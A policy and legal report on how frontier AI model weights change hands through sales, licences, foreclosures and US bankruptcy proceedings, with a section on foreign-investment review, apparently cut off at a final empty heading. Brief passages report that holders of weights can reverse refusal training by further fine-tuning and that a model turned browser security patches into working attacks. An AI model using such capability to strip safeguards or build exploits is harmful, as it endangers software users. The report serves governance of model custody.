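# Who holds frontier AI model weights after acquisitions, acqui-hires and bankruptcies

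## What model weights are and how they change hands

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. To train a model, a developer runs text, images or other data through a large network of simple arithmetic operations while a training program adjusts the numbers until the network gives useful answers. The result is a set of files. Anyone with the files and enough computing power can run the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open releases of AI models, explains that they can also alter it, because the weights hold what the model has learned.

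Companies treat model weights as property, selling them, licensing them and pledging them to lenders, and a bankruptcy court can auction them. Most of these transfers matter only to the parties. Transfers of frontier models, those among the most capable of their time, can matter to others because some of these models can do skilled work in attacking computer networks. A sale can deliver such a model to an unvetted owner, meaning one whose identity, security and intentions no public authority has checked.

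### Size and copies

According to Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, a finished model consists of a small file that sets out the architecture (which operations happen, and in what order) and a much larger file of weights. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, describe the weights file in lay terms as a statement that matrix 5 in layer 3 holds the values 0.1, 1.2 and so on, for billions of entries.

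Developers commonly store each weight, or parameter, in two bytes, so a model with one trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes. A portable drive that holds this much fits in a coat pocket, and a one-gigabit-per-second internet connection at full speed would transfer the model in about four and a half hours. One trillion parameters is a realistic size for a model in 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) lists Amazon's Ergo at 1.1 trillion parameters, which would take up 2.2 terabytes at two bytes each. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) gives a count of 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. That comes to 5.6 terabytes, which developers can halve by storing each parameter in one byte. Running such a model takes far more equipment than storing it, since the weights have to sit in the memory of a group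 of specialised chips, but cloud companies rent those chips out by the hour.

The buyer of model weights receives a copy, and the seller's copy stays where it was until somebody deletes it. A licence that lets a customer run the model on its own machines also creates a second full copy. Deletion is hard to prove because, even if the seller signs a certificate and lets an auditor search every machine on a list, the auditor cannot search a drive that nobody listed. The same issues apply to variants of the model, such as earlier snapshots from training, compressed versions, and versions fine-tuned (trained further) for a particular customer. Any of these may be nearly as useful as the main file.

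Several parties may hold a copy of a model's weights before any sale. The developer has several copies, and the cloud company that runs the model for the developer's customers has one on its servers. A licensee may also have one, as may whoever keeps the developer's backups. *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*, a briefing by the law firm Baker Donelson, adds escrow agents, who keep a copy for a customer and release it if the developer becomes insolvent. The firm recommends escrow and reports that it is becoming more common. Escrow makes sense for a customer who depends on the model, but it also means that the developer's failure can put another copy into circulation around the time when the developer has the fewest people left to keep track of it.

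### Title, licence, custody and access

Title, licence, custody and access are easy to confuse. Title is legal ownership of a model. A licence is permission to use a model that someone else owns, under set terms. Custody is possession of a usable copy, with or without a legal right to it. Access is the ability to query a model through an interface while its files stay on someone else's servers.

Access, custody, title and the right to use a model often belong to different parties. A company that builds an app on a commercial chatbot has only access, so if it fails it has no weights to sell. A cloud host can have custody without title or any right to use the model for itself. A backup firm that holds an encrypted file without the key does not have a usable copy. A buyer that has signed and paid may have title for weeks before it has custody, and a former licensee may keep custody long after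 its licence has expired.

*AI Assets in Bankruptcy*, a February 2026 article for insolvency lawyers by Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, uses part of this distinction. In its first case, a company has fine-tuned another firm's model and possesses the resulting files, but the underlying model is still licensed and carries its own restrictions. In its second, the company only has access through an interface, and what it can sell depends on whether the access contract allows transfer. The article deliberately leaves out companies that both develop a model and provide it to others, as frontier developers do. Of the three cases, this is the one where both title to the weights and custody of them could change through a single failure or takeover.

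Custody matters more than title for safety because whoever has custody of the weights can run the model immediately. Title determines who can sue and who gets paid.

### What the law protects

No statute creates a property right in model weights as such. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, applies copyright to the human-written code in an AI system and trade secret law to the weights. Dreyfus (2026), a French law firm, considers trade secret law the most coherent tool for protecting a trained model, which it says is neither a work that copyright protects as such nor a database under the European Union's special right for databases.

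Under section 1839 of title 18 of the U.S. Code (2021), information is a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out. The weights of a closed model, one that the developer keeps on its own or its host's servers, easily meet the second condition. Whether they meet the first depends on how the developer protects them. Baker Donelson points out that a company in distress has often cut its security staff and spending, and may struggle to show that its measures were still reasonable. A failing developer that neglects security can therefore lose both practical control of the files and its legal claim to them.

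Copyright would be a stronger right because it binds people who never signed an agreement. Whether it covers weights is uncertain, and Henderson and Lemley think it probably does not. First, American copyright requires a human author, and while people choose the data and the training method, an automated process sets the individual values. The US Copyright Office has compared a user's prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist, and Henderson and Lemley argue that a developer's control over billions of weights is at least as indirect. Second, the Copyright Act excludes any "procedure, process, system, method of operation", and weights arguably fall under that exclusion.

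Courts protect object code, the ones and zeros of an ordinary program, even though humans don't read it, just as they don't read weights. Henderson and Lemley distinguish the two because object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote by hand, and weights are not. Their argument is good, but no court has had to accept it. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) leaves open whether a developer's choice of data, algorithms and settings is enough to count as authorship. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) still finds no settled precedent but leans toward Henderson and Lemley's view.

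If weights amount to a compressed copy of the books and articles in the training data, the copyright owners of those works may have a claim against anyone who copies the file, including a buyer. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) concludes that the US copyright statute does not settle whether weights are such a copy.

All this weakens the conditions attached to weights when they change hands. A seller or licensor can prohibit military use or resale, but without copyright protection that ban is only a contract term, binding only the parties to the contract. Henderson and Lemley found in 2024 that no model developer had sued for damages or an injunction to enforce its terms of use. Trade secret law can also apply to a third party who knowingly acquires stolen files, but its protection ends once the secret becomes public.

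Trade secret protection is also weak when employees move to a rival. In June 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed, for the second time, a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI accusing OpenAI of poaching staff to obtain its secrets. The judge held that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). A rival that hires a team gets much of what the team knows about building a model, even without a copy of the weights.

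### The routes of transfer

The simplest way to acquire weights is to buy the shares of the company that owns them. The company still owns the weights and no file has to move, but the buyer can now tell the engineers to hand over a copy. Lawyers call this a change of control, and many contracts let the other party object or withdraw when it happens. According to Baker Donelson, these can include the licences of widely used open-weight models (models whose weights anyone may download).

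In an asset purchase, the buyer takes only the listed items, such as the weights, the code and certain contracts. The list matters more for weights than for machinery because weights can be copied. If the contract omits an earlier snapshot of the model or doesn't require the seller to delete its copies, the seller still has a working model and may be legally entitled to keep it.

In a licence-and-hire deal, a larger company pays to license a start-up's technology and hires its founders and main researchers, as Microsoft did with Inflection in 2024. The start-up continues to exist and keeps title to its weights. If the licence covers the weights, both companies then hold full copies, but the start-up has lost the people who knew how to look after its copy.

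If a developer borrows against its property and defaults, the secured lender may foreclose, which means taking and selling the collateral. Chafetz and colleagues first ask whether the borrower owns the asset and whether a security interest can attach to it. Baker Donelson warns that weights may not fit the standard descriptions of collateral. In practice, even a lender with a perfect claim needs someone who has the passwords.

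The last way weights change hands is a bankruptcy sale, in which a court approves the sale of a failed company's property for the benefit of its creditors. The buyer can't get better rights than the company had.

### Why the holder matters

Much of what makes a commercial model reasonably safe to offer to the public happens on the servers around the model, not in the weights. The developer filters questions and answers, monitors use for signs of abuse, and bans accounts. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 evaluation by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that these measures require control over access, so nobody can apply them universally once a model's weights are public. Developers also train the model itself to refuse harmful requests, but someone who has the weights can often reverse that with further training.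 Safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests of recent open-weight models.

The same reasoning applies to a private buyer, though on a smaller scale, because only one new owner gets the weights. A company with customers, insurers and a reputation has its own reasons to keep the filters running, but it can choose to switch them off. Outsiders may have no way of knowing if it does, whereas they can see when weights are released publicly.

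Baker Donelson notes that models lose value quickly as newer ones appear, and AISI's cost figures give a sense of how quickly. On short hacking exercises, the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model that Anthropic had released five months earlier. On the exercises that both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at advertised prices and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. Those are prices for running a model, not for buying its weights, but buyers won't pay much for weights when similar output sells elsewhere at a fraction of the price.

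An older model can still do everything it could do at release, and it becomes less dangerous only as defenders fix the weaknesses it can exploit. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from a research group that measures AI progress, gives an example from October 2026. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that was well behind the frontier, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. A company may therefore sell a model cheaply while it is still dangerous, and a buyer who wants it for that reason need not outbid anyone who expects to earn money from it.

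### The open-weight objection

The Firefox case also supports the main argument against worrying about who holds the weights of closed models. If an open-weight model can already do such things, guarding those weights looks pointless, because a malicious buyer could download an open model for free. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, contends in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that they have caught up with closed models on capability and price.

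The strength of the objection depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. On 3 December 2026, Raschka measured the lag by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the score of the best open-weight model. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Other measures of general ability fall in the same range. Epoch AI put the average at four months for January to May 2026, and Mozilla estimated about 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. The lag does not seem to be vanishing, since Epoch AI had found an average of about three months in October 2025.

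Open models are further behind in hacking, where the danger is most concrete. AISI found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated it at six to seven months in October 2026. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2, Z.ai's previous model, was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but that it was still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

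Supporters of custody reply that these months are the period of risk. AISI calls the gap a "preparation time", in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before the same abilities reach everyone without safeguards. An unvetted owner who obtains a new closed model gets those abilities early and cuts the preparation short. The published lags may also understate the head start of someone who acquires unreleased weights, because those lags count from public release and, as Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

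The reply seems right, but it applies to fewer cases than it might appear to. If freely downloadable models lag by seven months, the top of AISI's range, a buyer who receives a model two months after its release would have about five months before a comparable one is free to download. A year-old model would offer no more general ability than models that are already free. Companies that run out of money probably don't usually have the newest models, and a slow sale may use up any lead they had.

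Old weights can still expose personal information, however. Henderson and Lemley cite experiments in which researchers extracted personal information that language models had memorised from their training data. If a developer has trained a model on its users' private conversations, an equally capable open-weight model is no substitute for that model's weights, and the people in those conversations have an interest in who holds the weights, however old the model is.

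## How US insolvency law would treat model weights

Bankruptcy has more detailed rules than any other way weights change hands. They are in title 11 of the U.S. Code, known as the Bankruptcy Code. A company that hopes to survive, or to sell itself as a working business, usually files under Chapter 11, and its managers normally stay in charge as the debtor in possession. A company closing down usually files under Chapter 7, where a trustee takes over and sells its property. A debtor in possession has the same power to sell as a trustee, so most sale rules mention only the trustee.

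Congress wrote these rules long before anyone sold an AI model, and courts have had few chances to apply them to one. In *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*, a June note for the law firm Morgan Lewis, Feldsher, Alderson and Holihan (2026) found virtually no cases to guide judges. The 2025 bankruptcy of the app-building company Builder.ai mostly concerned allegations that the company exaggerated or faked its AI. Character.AI's bankruptcy, also in 2026, did include a sale. The statute therefore shows what a court could do with weights, but not what courts will do, and most of the leading cases concern very different property, such as waste oil and hospitals.

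### What the estate contains

When a company files for bankruptcy, what it owns becomes an estate that the trustee manages for the creditors. Under section 541 of title 11 of the U.S. Code (2011), the estate includes all of the company's "legal or equitable interests" in property, wherever the property is and whoever holds it. This definition is broad enough to cover weights even if copyright does not protect them. Courts have already applied it to another digital asset its drafters did not foresee. In the Celsius case, a New York bankruptcy court held in 2023 that stablecoins (cryptocurrency meant to keep a steady price) belonged to the estate and that the company could sell them, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *§ 363*, a digest of rulings.

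The estate also extends to copies of the weights on other people's machines. Section 542 requires anyone holding property that the trustee could sell to deliver it, and in *United States v. Whiting Pools* (1983) the U.S. Supreme Court applied that duty even to tax officials who had seized a company's property before it filed. In principle, the duty also covers copies held abroad. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Reflections on the Extraterritorial Application of the Bankruptcy Code* cites a 1998 appeals court decision that "wherever located" includes foreign countries. But a foreign host with no American business may ignore a U.S. court's order. A host that delivers the weights may still keep a copy, so a trustee who wants sole custody also needs an order to delete any remaining copies.

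Private promises do little to keep weights out of the estate. Under section 541(c), weights enter the estate despite any contract or law that restricts their transfer, including a lab's agreement with its investors never to transfer them. A trust might work better, because if the lab has only legal title and someone else is entitled to the benefit of the property, the estate gets only the legal title. A lab could in theory put its weights in such a trust, but a judge would probably be suspicious of one that let the lab go on using and profiting from them as an owner would.

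A tax-exempt charity in bankruptcy can transfer property to a business only under the conditions that would apply outside bankruptcy, which usually involve the state's attorney general. This rule protects model weights that the charity itself owns, but it does not apply directly to weights owned by a commercial subsidiary, as they would be in most structures that a developer might use to raise money.

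### Selling the weights

Section 363 of title 11 of the U.S. Code lets a trustee sell property outside the ordinary course of business after notice and a hearing, but it contains no test for approving the sale. Silberglied (2021) observes in *Can a Lower Bid for a Debtor's Assets Be Approved as "Better"?* that the Code does not state what a sale should achieve, so judges have supplied the standard. They ask whether the seller has used sound business judgment, and they almost universally expect the seller to try to get the most value for creditors.

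A seller must also have a good reason to sell at all. Bloomberg Law's *So You Want to Sell (or Buy) A Company Under Section 363?* recounts the 1983 *Lionel* case, in which an appeals court reversed the approval of a sale of shares because the creditors' insistence and the risk of delay did not justify it. Opponents had argued that the shares were not losing value. A seller of weights would have an easier case because a model can lose much of its value in months. The court would also need to move fast for the same reason, leaving less time to investigate the buyer.

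The usual procedure starts with an initial bid from a stalking horse bidder. The debtor asks the judge to approve bidding rules, holds an auction if rivals appear, and returns for a second hearing on the winning bid. Bidding rules commonly require bidders to prove that they can pay, but section 363 doesn't require anyone to check how well they would secure dangerous model weights.

Buyers like these sales because they can take the property "free and clear" of other people's interests in it. Section 363(f) permits this if any one of five conditions holds:

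- other law allows a sale free of the interest;
- the holder of the interest consents;
- the interest is a lien, and the price exceeds the total value of all liens on the property;
- there is a genuine dispute about the interest;
- a court could make the holder accept money instead.

The last condition could undo a promise about safety. Suppose a lab took a foundation's grant and promised in return never to sell its model to a weapons maker. A judge might decide that money can compensate the foundation for a breach and approve such a sale, leaving the foundation with a claim against an estate that cannot pay its debts in full. The foundation's best reply would be section 363(e), which requires a court to prohibit or condition a sale if necessary to protect another party's interest in the property. Silberglied describes a 2009 case in which a bankruptcy court rejected a much higher bid for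 a professional hockey team because the bidder could not protect the league's right to decide where its teams play. A right to decide who may run a model looks somewhat similar, but the foundation would first have to show that it had an interest in the weights themselves and not merely a promise from their owner.

A free-and-clear order can protect a buyer from claims that arise out of the old owner's conduct, but it does not cover what the buyer does after the sale. In 2016 an appeals court confirmed the protection for claims that flow from the debtor's ownership of the assets (American Bankruptcy Institute, 2025). *The New Distressed Asset*, a guide to AI bankruptcies from the law firm Spencer Fane, warns that a buyer who runs a model trained on pirated books may be liable for its own use of the model, whatever the sale order provides. By the same logic, a safety law that applies to whoever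 operates a model would apply to a buyer who operates it.

Under section 363(m), a sale to a good-faith buyer stands even if a higher court later decides that the judge should not have approved it, unless someone obtained a stay before the sale closed. Judges assessing good faith mainly look for fraud and collusion in the bidding, so a buyer can qualify without explaining what it plans to do with the model. A stay matters more than usual for weights because the buyer might keep copies even if the transfer is later reversed.

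Lenders have a further advantage under section 363(k). A lender with a valid lien can bid the debt it is owed instead of cash, unless the court orders otherwise "for cause". A fund with a $500 million loan secured on a lab's weights can thus bid $500 million without new money, and cash bidders have to beat that figure. A fund that never meant to run an AI model can end up owning one this way. But if the lender failed to perfect the lien, by skipping the filing or other step that makes it effective against outsiders, the trustee can set it aside. The American Bankruptcy Institute (2019) discusses this risk for intellectual property in general.

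### How far a judge can weigh public safety

At the sale hearing, the debtor has to show that the winner made what the law firm Goodwin (2024) calls the "highest or otherwise best bid". The word "best" gives the debtor some room to reject the highest bid. Silberglied finds that courts have used it mainly when the lower bidder would take on some of the company's debts, when it would close so much sooner that the estate would save more in running costs than it lost in price, or when the higher bid was likely to fall through. In each case, the lower bid wins because creditors can expect more money from it.

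Silberglied found only one reported opinion on whether a seller may take a bid that is worse for creditors because it is better for other people. In *After Six* (1993), a clothing company's union wanted the court to prefer a lower bidder that intended to rehire former staff. The judge wrote that "societal needs" could justify a lower bid and expressed dismay that the company had ignored the jobs, but approved the higher bid because the choice belonged to the company. The remark about societal needs did not decide the case, and when Silberglied wrote, no later court had relied on it to accept a lower bid.

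In 2020, a Texas court nearly had to decide whether a judge can consider public policy when choosing between bids. A lender had bid $1.1 million of the debt it was owed for some oilfield equipment, while a competing cash offer of $1 million might have saved up to ten jobs. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Bring Me a Higher Bid* reports that the judge leaned towards the lower offer if the law allowed it, but the parties settled before he ruled. The article argues that judges should be able to weigh public interests, but concedes that it is unclear whether they can, since they can act only within the Bankruptcy Code.

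Cases involving hospitals and charities are slightly better precedents. In *United Healthcare* (1997), a New Jersey court upheld a bankrupt hospital's choice of a buyer that would keep it open, and wrote that price was not paramount. Silberglied doubts that the case applies widely, because the seller was a nonprofit and the chosen bid was also the higher and safer one. A public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as profit, might argue that its board can choose a safer buyer. Several AI developers are public benefit corporations, but Silberglied found no ruling on how such a board should weigh a public benefit against a higher price.

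The seller's choice therefore matters more than the judge's view of the bidders. If a lab's board picks the more secure of two close bids and explains why, a judge will probably accept it. If the board picks a shell company because it bids the most, a worried judge has few grounds to block the sale. If the board gives up hundreds of millions of dollars for the sake of safety, the creditors will object, and most of the case law supports them.

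### An invented auction

A law that requires a government agency to approve the buyer would affect which bidder wins, even if the bankruptcy judge cared only about money. Suppose a failed lab auctions its best model. A shell company with foreign backers bids $900 million, and an established lab whose security the government has already checked bids $700 million. If no law requires approval, either bidder could close immediately, so the shell company wins by $200 million.

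Now suppose that the buyer needs approval, which the established lab already has. The shell has a 60% chance of getting it, and the decision takes six months. Keeping the company running in the meantime costs the estate $20 million a month. If the agency refuses, the trustee has to sell an older model to whoever is left, for $400 million. Silberglied describes the comparison of risky bids as a multiplication of price by the chance of closing. Adding the fallback price and the cost of waiting gives the expected value of the shell's bid:

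0.6 × $900m + 0.4 × $400m − 6 × $20m = $580m

The established lab's $700 million offer is now better by $120 million. The trustee can choose it and defend the choice to creditors without mentioning safety.

The result is sensitive to the terms of the deal, however, as the table shows.

| Change to the example | Expected value of the shell's bid |
|---|---|
| No change | $580m |
| The chance of approval rises to 84% | $700m |
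| The shell raises its bid to $1.1 billion | $700m |
| The shell pays the running costs while it waits | $700m |
| The established lab promises to pay its full $700m if the agency refuses the shell | $700m |
| The shell pays the running costs and the established lab makes that promise | $820m |

A bidder willing and able to pay enough can therefore offset the effect on price and rank first again, but the agency can still refuse approval.

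The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Changed Circumstances in § 363 Sales* describes a real case similar to this example, the bankruptcy of the telecoms company TAG Mobile. At an auction in April 2020, the top bidder offered $3.75 million and a backup bidder offered $3.70 million. More than a year later, the top bidder still did not have the regulatory approvals it needed. The trustee went back to the backup bidder, who would now pay only $2.7 million, and the court approved the sale at that price. The backup bidder's price had fallen 27% in about fifteen months, and a model that was near the frontier at the time of the auction could lose much more of its value over a similar period.

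Section 363 already provides for antitrust review. If a sale is large enough to need an antitrust filing, the competition authorities have 15 days to examine it, and they can extend that period. In the invented auction, this review would favour the shell, which has no other AI business and so raises no competition concerns, over the established lab, whose purchase would remove a rival's model from the market. A trustee who discounts bids for legal risk might therefore have to discount the lab's bid, even though the lab is the safer buyer. CFIUS's separate review of foreign purchases could count against the shell, if its foreign backing comes to light.

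### Licences when the lab fails

Licensees that lawfully hold copies of the weights may keep them after a sale. Their licences are usually executory contracts, meaning that both sides still have obligations to perform. Under section 365 of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code, the trustee can assume such a contract (keep it, and sometimes assign it to a buyer) or reject it, which counts as a breach.

In *Lubrizol* (1985), an appeals court let a bankrupt company reject a technology licence. The Congressional Research Service (1988) explained that a bill before Congress would change the outcome in such cases. Congress enacted the change that year as section 365(n), which lets the licensee keep its rights.

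Suppose a hospital group pays a lab $5 million a year to run the lab's model on the hospitals' own computers. The licence has two years left, and the group has a right to renew it for two more. The lab goes bankrupt, and the trustee rejects the licence because supporting the model costs more than the fee. The hospital group can treat the licence as over and claim damages alongside the other creditors, or it can keep using the model for up to four years. If it keeps using the model, it must pay the full $5 million each year and give up any right to deduct its losses from those payments.

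If the contract entitles the group to a copy of the weights that it has not yet received, the trustee must provide one on written request. The trustee also cannot stop an escrow agent from releasing a copy that the contract promises. The group keeps what it had on the day before the bankruptcy, but it cannot make anyone fix faults, update the safety filters or supply the next version. The model may now have no developer maintaining it.

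The group's choice depends on whether weights are "intellectual property" as the Code defines it. The definition covers trade secrets, patents and copyrighted works, but only to the extent that other law protects them. Baker Donelson thinks a licence to weights probably qualifies if the owner guards them as trade secrets. If a failing lab neglects security and loses trade secret protection, its customers could therefore lose their rights under section 365(n).

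A customer that only queries the model through an interface is in a weaker position, because it may be buying a service. It would have to rely on *Mission Product v. Tempnology* (2019), in which the Supreme Court held that rejecting a contract breaches it but does not cancel the rights it granted. Those rights are worth little once nobody is running the servers. In an earlier ruling in the same dispute, *In re Tempnology*, the First Circuit held that an exclusive right to sell products made with a company's patented technology was not a right to the technology itself, so section 365(n) did not preserve it. A company with the exclusive right to sell a chatbot built on the failed lab's model might likewise lose that right.

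According to Baker Donelson, a sale under section 363 generally cannot remove the rights that section 365(n) preserves. A court could therefore approve a carefully vetted buyer for the weights while unvetted licensees keep working copies.

### Licences when the customer fails

The rules favour the lab when its customer goes bankrupt. Under section 365(c), the customer's trustee cannot assign a contract without the other party's consent if the law, independently of the contract, lets that party refuse a substitute. Courts generally apply this to non-exclusive patent and copyright licences. A lab that has licensed its model to a start-up could therefore stop a buyer it distrusts from taking over the licence. This is one of the few existing vetoes over who gets a model, but it belongs to a private company, which might use it only to demand a higher price.

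In some federal circuits, the start-up cannot even keep the licence for itself. Feldsher and colleagues list the Third, Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits as those where courts bar a debtor from assuming a licence that it could not hypothetically assign. Courts in the First and Fifth Circuits ask whether the debtor actually plans to assign it. The stricter test applies in Delaware, where many large companies file, and in California, where many AI companies are based.

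The lab may not be able to rely on this veto, because it is unclear whether copyright protects weights. Most of the cases rest on federal patent and copyright law. If weights are only trade secrets, the lab has to show that trade secret law also lets it refuse a substitute. A judge could instead decide that the restriction comes only from the contract, and section 365(f) overrides most contractual bans on assignment.

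A lab might try to protect itself with a clause that ends the licence and requires the customer to delete the weights if the customer becomes insolvent. Section 365(e) of the Bankruptcy Code makes most such clauses unenforceable once the bankruptcy has begun. A Senate report on the Code explains that these clauses frequently hamper a company's attempt to recover, since the company would lose its most useful contracts just when it needs them. Section 365(e) exempts contracts that the other party could refuse to have assigned, so the clause may work if the lab has that right under section 365(c). Labs would do better to tie deletion to something other than insolvency, such as a failed security audit, though they would still normally need the court's permission to act on the clause during the case.

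### The existing public-interest limits

A few limits in the Bankruptcy Code put a public interest ahead of creditors. One of them began with Toysmart, an online toy shop that failed in 2000 and tried to sell its customer list after promising customers it would never share their information. The Federal Trade Commission sued to stop the sale, and Disney, which owned most of Toysmart, paid to have the list destroyed. In 2005 Congress wrote a version of the Commission's position into section 363(b)(1).

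The rule applies if a company's privacy policy forbids the transfer of personal information and is still in force when the company files for bankruptcy. If a sale would break the policy, a consumer privacy ombudsman must investigate and report to the judge. The judge may approve the sale only after considering its circumstances and finding that no one has shown it would violate other law. Spencer Fane notes that the ombudsman cannot veto the sale. Courts used this procedure in 2025 for the genetic data of 23andMe's customers.

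An ombudsman might have a role in a sale of weights if the lab had trained the model on its users' private conversations and researchers could extract those conversations from the weights. Data that the lab took from public websites would probably not count, because the Code's definition of personally identifiable information covers details that people gave the company to obtain a product or service. The procedure concerns only privacy, so a model that had memorised no personal information would not need an ombudsman, even if it was excellent at hacking into power stations.

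*Midlantic* (1986) is the leading case on abandoning dangerous property. Quanta, a waste-oil company, went bankrupt with more than 400,000 gallons of contaminated oil in New Jersey and 70,000 gallons in leaking containers in New York. The Bankruptcy Code lets a trustee abandon worthless or burdensome property, and Quanta's trustee abandoned both sites. At the New York site, the trustee dismissed the guards and shut down the fire-suppression system, and the state had to spend about $2.5 million on the cleanup. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a trustee may not abandon property in violation of a state law reasonably designed to protect public health or safety "from identified hazards".

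A trustee could similarly stop paying the security staff and leave the weights on a server that nobody monitors. *Midlantic* would apply only if a law already required the owner to protect them. The case also concerns abandonment. Nobody wanted to buy the waste oil, but a dangerous model may attract buyers because it is dangerous, and a trustee with a buyer has no reason to abandon it.

A bankruptcy filing automatically stops most lawsuits and seizures against the company, but the police-power exception in section 362(b)(4) of title 11 of the U.S. Code exempts governments that are enforcing their police and regulatory powers. The exception also names inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention. According to an American Bankruptcy Institute account, senators worried that a company could file for bankruptcy to keep those inspectors out, and they decided to clarify the exception for regulators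 in general at the same time. The present wording allows a regulator to act against property of the estate as well as the company.

The exception to the automatic stay is meant for protecting the public, not for collecting money, and courts should read it narrowly, according to a legislative statement printed with the U.S. Code. Courts still apply it to safety enforcement, as in a 2025 ruling by a federal court in Pennsylvania that Kotler and Heaton (2026) discuss in *Stay Doesn't Shield Debtor from Safety-Driven Enforcement Actions*. A regulator that already had the legal power to lock down a lab's servers could therefore probably do so the day after the lab filed for bankruptcy, but the exception does not itself grant that power.

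Section 959(b) of title 28 of the U.S. Code requires trustees and debtors in possession to manage property according to state law, as any other owner would have to, even if they lack the money to comply. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Judicial Code 959(b) and the Stay Part II* describes a Maine case in which the court held that a wood company had to meet the conditions of an air emissions licence even though it could not afford to. It is less clear how far the duty binds a trustee who is only selling off assets. If a state required the owners of frontier models to keep a certain standard of security, section 959(b) would at least make a lab in Chapter 11 maintain that standard while it looked for a buyer.

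None of these limits, on its own, stops the sale of weights that are dangerous but lawful to own. *Midlantic*, the police-power exception and section 959(b) all depend on another law that restricts what the owner may do, and the ombudsman protects only privacy. If a state or federal law restricted who may hold a frontier model, those first three limits would become useful, and the law would probably bind a trustee without any change to the Bankruptcy Code.

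### Exits with less court oversight

A failing company can also change hands without a bankruptcy case. If it defaults on a secured loan, the lender can usually foreclose under state commercial law. The lender notifies the company and certain other creditors, then sells the collateral at a public or private sale. The sale must be commercially reasonable, which mainly concerns the price and how the lender conducts it. The lender can instead keep the collateral and cancel the debt if the company agrees and no other creditor entitled to object does so. No judge has to approve the new owner in either case.

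In an assignment for the benefit of creditors, the company transfers its property to a private assignee, who sells it and shares out the proceeds. State law governs the process. Delaware's Court of Chancery supervises assignments there, but in California an assignee can complete one without going to court, and a sale may take only weeks. For a small AI start-up with one large lender, either route is cheaper than Chapter 11.

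Buyers in a private sale give up the advantages of a sale in court, which the American Bankruptcy Institute (2018) says include far more certainty that the seller's liabilities will not follow the assets. A buyer who plans to keep an established business running will often pay for that certainty. A shell company that wants only a copy of the weights has less use for it, and may prefer a private sale so that it doesn't have to explain who its owners are at a public hearing.

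These exits have one safety advantage over bankruptcy. The Code's ban on clauses triggered by insolvency applies only in bankruptcy, so if a struggling start-up chooses an assignment instead, a lab that licensed its model to the start-up may be able to cancel the licence and demand deletion of the weights.

Britain's main rescue procedure, administration, involves the court less than Chapter 11 does. Directors or a major lender can usually appoint an administrator, a licensed insolvency practitioner, without a hearing. The administrator is an officer of the court but can normally sell the business without a judge's approval, sometimes within hours of the appointment under a prearranged deal. Since 2021, an early sale of all or a substantial part of the company's assets to people connected with it has needed either the creditors' approval or an independent evaluator's report. This rule protects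 creditors from a cheap sale to insiders, but it does not apply to other buyers, even if nobody has vetted them.

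## Laws that screen foreign buyers and exports of weights

Most of the public-interest limits in bankruptcy law depend on another law that restricts who may hold dangerous property. The closest existing laws are foreign investment laws, which let a government review who buys a company, and export controls, which require a licence to send sensitive technology abroad. Governments used both against AI companies in 2026. An American export order led Anthropic to withdraw two frontier models, and China made Meta give up an AI company it had already bought.

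### Foreign purchases and CFIUS

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a Treasury-led group of federal agencies that reviews foreign investments for national security risk. Its main power is to review any transaction that could give a foreign person control of a US business. The statute, reprinted in Counsel Stack's *Authority to review certain mergers, acquisitions, and takeovers*, defines control as the power to decide important matters, "whether exercised or not exercised". A foreign fund that owned only a fifth of a lab might therefore control it if the fund could dismiss the chief executive.

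The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 (FIRRMA) also lets CFIUS review some smaller stakes in companies that deal with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or Americans' sensitive personal data. CFIUS can review these stakes only if the investor gains something besides shares. Manatt's *CFIUS Considerations for Foreign Lenders in the Wake of COVID-19* quotes the regulation's examples, which include a board seat and a say in how the company uses or releases critical technologies. Most critical technologies already need an export licence for certain destinations.

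Filing with CFIUS is usually voluntary. The parties can submit a declaration, which should generally be no longer than five pages according to a Treasury notice on govinfo, and CFIUS responds within 30 days. A full notice starts a 45-day review, which can lead to a 45-day investigation and then a 15-day period for the President to decide. The parties must file at least 30 days before closing in some deals where the investor has foreign government backing, and in some deals involving critical technologies that the investor would need a licence to receive.

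CFIUS can clear a deal or negotiate conditions, such as keeping the buyer's foreign staff away from certain servers. The President can suspend or prohibit a deal. Moore & Van Allen's *New Treasury Department Regulations Expand CFIUS Authority* warns that parties who skip a voluntary filing leave their deal open to intervention later. That risk gives most companies a good reason to file, but it is a weaker deterrent when the deal includes weights, because the buyer may keep copies even if the deal is undone.

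### Bankruptcy sales and bare assets

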